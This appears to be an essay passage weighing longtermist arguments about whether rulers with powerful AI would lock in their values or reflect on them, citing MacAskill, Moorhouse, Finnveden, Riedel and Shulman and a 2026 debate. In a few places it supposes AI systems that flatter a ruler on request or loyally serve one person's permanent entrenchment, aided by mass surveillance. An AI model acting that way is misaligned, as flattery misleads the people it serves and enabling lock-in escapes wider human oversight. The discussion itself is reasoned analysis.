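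MacAskill also says moral progress may depend on generations replacing one another, as the physicist Max Planck thought scientific progress did. Spain's change of course after Franco would be an example, at least by the standards of most Spaniards today. It depended on Franco not knowing what his heir was thinking. If he could have read the prince's mind in 1969, he could have chosen someone else. Torres del Moral notes that Franco later spoke of a second possible heir, the prince's cousin Alfonso, who had married Franco's granddaughter.

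## What do writers on the long-term future expect rulers to do?

Franco had to guess what his heir believed, and he died before learning that he had guessed wrong. Writers on the long-term future ask what rulers without those limits would do. Some expect such rulers to keep their values from changing, while others expect them to grow wiser. These writers often seem to disagree more than they do, because three predictions are easy to confuse.

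| Prediction | What the religious ruler does | What happens to her faith |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate protection | Sees that an inquiry could end her faith, and rules that out | Survives if the arrangement works |
| Neglect | Never orders a serious inquiry | May survive out of habit, or may drift |
| Open reflection | Orders an inquiry and acts on the result | Depends on the inquiry |

All three could leave her country just as devout five hundred years later. The argument for goal preservation supports only the prediction that rulers will deliberately protect their values. Evidence that powerful people are incurious supports the prediction that they will neglect reflection, but it doesn't show that they fear changing their minds.

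### Ten more years in power

MacAskill argues in a Forethought essay that having power later helps people promote whatever they value, and that they must fight to keep it because others want it too. Leaving one's values unprotected might even seem morally reckless, since a liberal who did so would risk a fascist takeover, and a fascist would risk losing to communism or liberal democracy.

Rulers could end up ruling forever without planning that far ahead. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

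"Very likely" has to mean a higher probability at each stage for this to work. If the leaders had a 90 percent chance of surviving each stage, they would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, which would cover 10,230 years. If they instead halved the risk at each stage, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, their chance of surviving any number of stages would stay above 81 percent. Since each stage is twice as long as the one before, the risk per year would have to fall by three-quarters each time.

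The leaders might also start by securing only their own positions, and entrench particular laws later. They might even begin for respectable reasons. MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to bring dangers such as easily made bioweapons and very persuasive new ideologies. Mass surveillance could reduce those dangers but also make the leaders harder to remove.

His evidence that people would try this is historical. The crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot all purged their own parties. These cases are strong evidence that rulers suppress beliefs they dislike, but these rulers, like Franco and Mao, were attacking other people's beliefs or loyalties rather than guarding against changes in their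 own.

Lock-in escape velocity therefore explains how a ruler could keep power for ever, but not whether she would let her own values change. She could rule for a thousand years and spend all of them reflecting. The charge of recklessness doesn't answer this question either, because it concerns rivals taking over. It applies to the ruler's own change of mind only if she thinks of her later self as a kind of rival, as Parfit's nobleman did. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reflect at length or give up power, though he thinks dictatorship makes extensive reflection less likely.

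### Rulers who never ask

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on what is good confusing or senseless, assume that their present views would survive such reflection, or see their more reflective self as unpleasantly alien.

These attitudes lead to different predictions. A ruler who finds the idea senseless will neglect it. One who is sure her views would survive reflection might skip it as pointless or allow it as harmless. Only a ruler who finds her reflective self alien has a motive to protect her values from reflection, perhaps by accepting it only within limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate how common each attitude is. The psychological studies fit the confident ruler best, since the people in them mostly underestimated how much they would change.

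Great wealth might make rulers more curious about what is good, because once they had everything they wanted for themselves, they might spend the rest on doing good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this argument has some force, but they cite what billionaires give now as evidence against it. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. This is only weak evidence, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, and it measures generosity rather than reflection. They also point out that selfish wants need not run out, since someone might collect galaxies or always want more shrines to their own image.

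In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said that people with total power are less likely to reflect well on their values, because good reflection tends to come from dealing with other people. Wiblin thought it came especially from dealing with equals, and had noticed that people who gain influence in an organisation stop getting the disagreement that sharpens their ideas. Neither of them offered systematic evidence for this.

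MacAskill also said in the interview that any single actor would probably hold the wrong moral view even after reflecting. This is a reason to worry about one-person rule even if the ruler is open-minded, but it isn't a prediction that she will refuse to reflect.

Whether rulers neglect to reflect may depend on how companies design AI. MacAskill told Wiblin that many people have no very strong views on the decisions they will hand to AI advisers, and will let the advisers guide them more as trust grows. He would like AI to have some concern for others and to encourage its users to think again, rather than act as a passive tool. Such an adviser might raise a question the religious ruler had never thought to ask, but she might not choose that kind of adviser.

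### Rulers who would refuse on purpose

The clearest prediction that rulers would deliberately protect their values is about a minority of them. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that fanatics deliberately resist changing their views, since their ideologies forbid criticism and treat doubters as evil. It makes the same prediction about malevolent people who approve of their own malevolence. Some people with sadistic or psychopathic traits would get rid of those traits if they could, but others see empathy as weakness and would want to stay as they are.

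The essay also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who expects some people to want an AI "to help me promote that religion, not to help me question it". Karnofsky sees no reason to assume that a head of state with very bad values would become nice after becoming powerful.

It is uncertain how many people are like this. One rough estimate, based mainly on surveys about support for ideological violence, is that 500 million to a billion people hold fanatical views, or about 6 to 12 percent of the world. Those surveys don't show whether the respondents would let an AI question their faith, however. The share of fanatics among rulers could be higher, because people who are certain of their cause may be readier to seize power by force, as Lenin and Mao did. But not all ruthless rulers are fanatics, and a conqueror with no doctrine to protect might be quite willing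 to reflect.

### Growing certain without closing the question

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's Forethought report gives several reasons why people might want a stable future. Some past authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence. Any group with a preference about the future may be tempted to stop the world from straying too far from it. For example, libertarians might want permanent limits on interference with personal freedom. Many groups would also agree that certain things must never happen, such as the use of a weapon that could destroy civilisation.

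People who have no idea what they want may also seek stability so that they or their descendants can think in peace, rather than to protect their opinions.

The report also argues that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1 percent a year, the probability is 63 percent after a thousand years and over 99 percent after five thousand. This is a reason to expect some kind of stability in the end, but not to expect that any ruler will have planned it.

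Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody might want an institution whose goal they could not later change, but they describe how lock-in could happen gradually even if nobody wanted such an institution.

Suppose the nine-member council from earlier is unsure what it values. It begins by making the country stable for a few decades, perhaps only to survive the upheaval that rapid AI progress could bring. It doesn't yet have to commit the resources for permanent stability, invent all the technology for it, or agree on what to preserve. But some of the work comes mostly at the start, such as setting up a system to enforce treaties or to check that important AIs are loyal. Once the council has done that work, extending the stability much further may take little extra effort.

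Meanwhile, the members keep thinking. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that they abandon the national religion in the first century, and that this chance halves every century as they grow surer of their views. At the start, the religion has about an even chance of lasting for ever. If it survives five centuries, the chance rises to 98 percent. The chance of change falls much as it does in lock-in escape velocity, but because the members grow more confident rather than because they gain more control. The religion can become locked in this way without anyone forbidding questions, and there may be no particular day on which it happened.

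Whether this kind of lock-in would be bad depends on why the members grew confident. They might have answered every good objection, or they might have spent five centuries hearing only one another's views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman present gradual lock-in as a possibility but give no evidence of how often it would happen.

### Why secure power might open a ruler's mind

Two writers debated in 2026 what would happen if powerful AI obeyed one person or a few. The more optimistic one thinks secure power would make most people better.

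The optimist argues that power seems to corrupt because rulers have always had to compete for it. Many monarchs and their families risked torture and death if the monarch lost. A ruler with a loyal superhuman AI would have no such fear, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. The optimist believes that most people wish others more good than harm, and are more likely to act on this when they are safe.

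Such a ruler would also be better informed. A party chief in the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered to meet the target that production collapsed in later years. An honest AI would have warned Khrushchev. The optimist expects a ruler to hear harsh criticism and to ask the AI whether the critics have a point. The AI would flatter the ruler only if asked to, and the ruler would remember having asked.

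The optimist says little about deliberate protection, only that people don't usually lock themselves into their current opinions and that a ruler who already had secure power would give up freedom by doing so. But people have never had a reliable way to lock in their opinions, so we can't infer much from their past behaviour about what they would do with one. How much a ruler would value that freedom also depends on what the ruler wants. A self-interested ruler may well want to keep his options open, but if the religious ruler mainly wants her country to be devout in a thousand years, her freedom to abandon the faith puts that goal at risk.

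The optimist puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent if one powerful person controlled superhuman AI for as long as they liked. The remaining 1 to 10 percent is the risk that this person would be horrible, with terrible results. The optimist expects most people in that position to eventually settle on something like freedom and prosperity for everyone, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects.

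None of these figures is the probability that a ruler would choose open reflection. When a reader doubted that rulers would improve, the optimist answered that they wouldn't have to change their values. They would only need to care about other people's welfare slightly more than they wanted those people to suffer, and then tell the AI to make life better. If that is right, the future could go well even if the ruler never reflected, so the optimist's confidence about outcomes is weak evidence about which procedure a ruler would choose.

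The optimist concedes that the support from psychology is indirect, that the estimates are very uncertain, and that the essay's main historical example, Russian serfdom, rests entirely on answers from two AI models. The optimist also accepts that leaders attract flatterers, cling to bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that they might order an AI to flatter them. These habits could keep a ruler's values from changing for a while, but the optimist doubts that they would do so for ever.

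### Comfort, flattery and the wrong wish

The other debater, the pessimist, argues that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. King Leopold II was good to Belgians while his agents brutalised the Congolese. The optimist answers that Leopold wanted rubber, whereas a ruler with advanced AI would need nothing from anyone. The pessimist replies that the early United States did not need Native Americans either, and that this did not protect them. These historical cases are about how rulers treat their subjects, and hardly bear on whether rulers would question their own values.

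The pessimist's point about flattery is more relevant. Rulers have always liked advisers who agree with them, and may refuse an AI that second-guesses them. The pessimist cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what officials do with it. A ruler whom everyone flattered might come to see other people as less important, or even less real. Her values would then have changed a great deal without any reflection. If the religious ruler foresaw this, she might want to protect her values from her courtiers more than from philosophy.

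The debaters agree more than their essays suggest. The optimist's main fear is giving everyone AI that can build terrible weapons, while the pessimist's is giving it to a few overlords. Both would rather that nobody built such AI, or that it followed good values instead of orders.

One reader objected that comfort makes people complacent. People often make moral and intellectual progress because they have to or because they are unhappy, and many turn to self-improvement only when entertainment stops satisfying them. AI could supply entertainment that never stops satisfying them. The reader imagines a three-year-old whose AI grants every wish, and who never matures unless they ask to. Such a child would probably not grow into a wise adult, and an adult ruler might not become any wiser either. This objection supports the view that rulers would neglect to reflect, but it is an intuition about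 human nature, as is the optimist's belief that safety improves people.

Another reader pointed out that many people are already safe and healthy, yet still worry about what others think of them. A ruler might therefore reshape the culture to make sure people admired her. The optimist agreed that social standing would still matter, but thought the easiest way to win approval would be to give people good lives.

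Even a ruler who lives forever might never ask her AI to help her become wiser, as the reader who warned about complacency noted. Boredom could eventually lead her to ask, but she might first make some other request that alters her mind so that she never does. For example, she might have the AI remove her capacity for boredom or guilt, with no thought of protecting her values.

Let a be the chance each year that she asks for open reflection, and b the chance that she makes a change that rules it out. If both stay small and constant, the chance that she reflects first is about

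a / (a + b)

If a is 1 percent and b is 3 percent, she has a 25 percent chance of reflecting first. If b is instead 0.1 percent, the chance is 91 percent. Living longer makes it more certain that one of the two will happen, but doesn't make reflection more likely to come first. The optimist therefore needs a to be much larger than b, and nobody has data on either. The danger might be greatest in the early years, when a ruler has just gained the power to change her mind and knows little about using it.

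A ruler who sincerely asks an AI to help her reflect might still not reach the conclusions the optimist expects. The same reader suggested that an AI favoring consistency would point out contradictions in what she said and offer to help resolve them. A different AI might tell her, truthfully, that she would be happier if she studied Confucianism or Scientology. Even if she followed the advice with an open mind, her conclusions might depend mostly on which company had built the AI.
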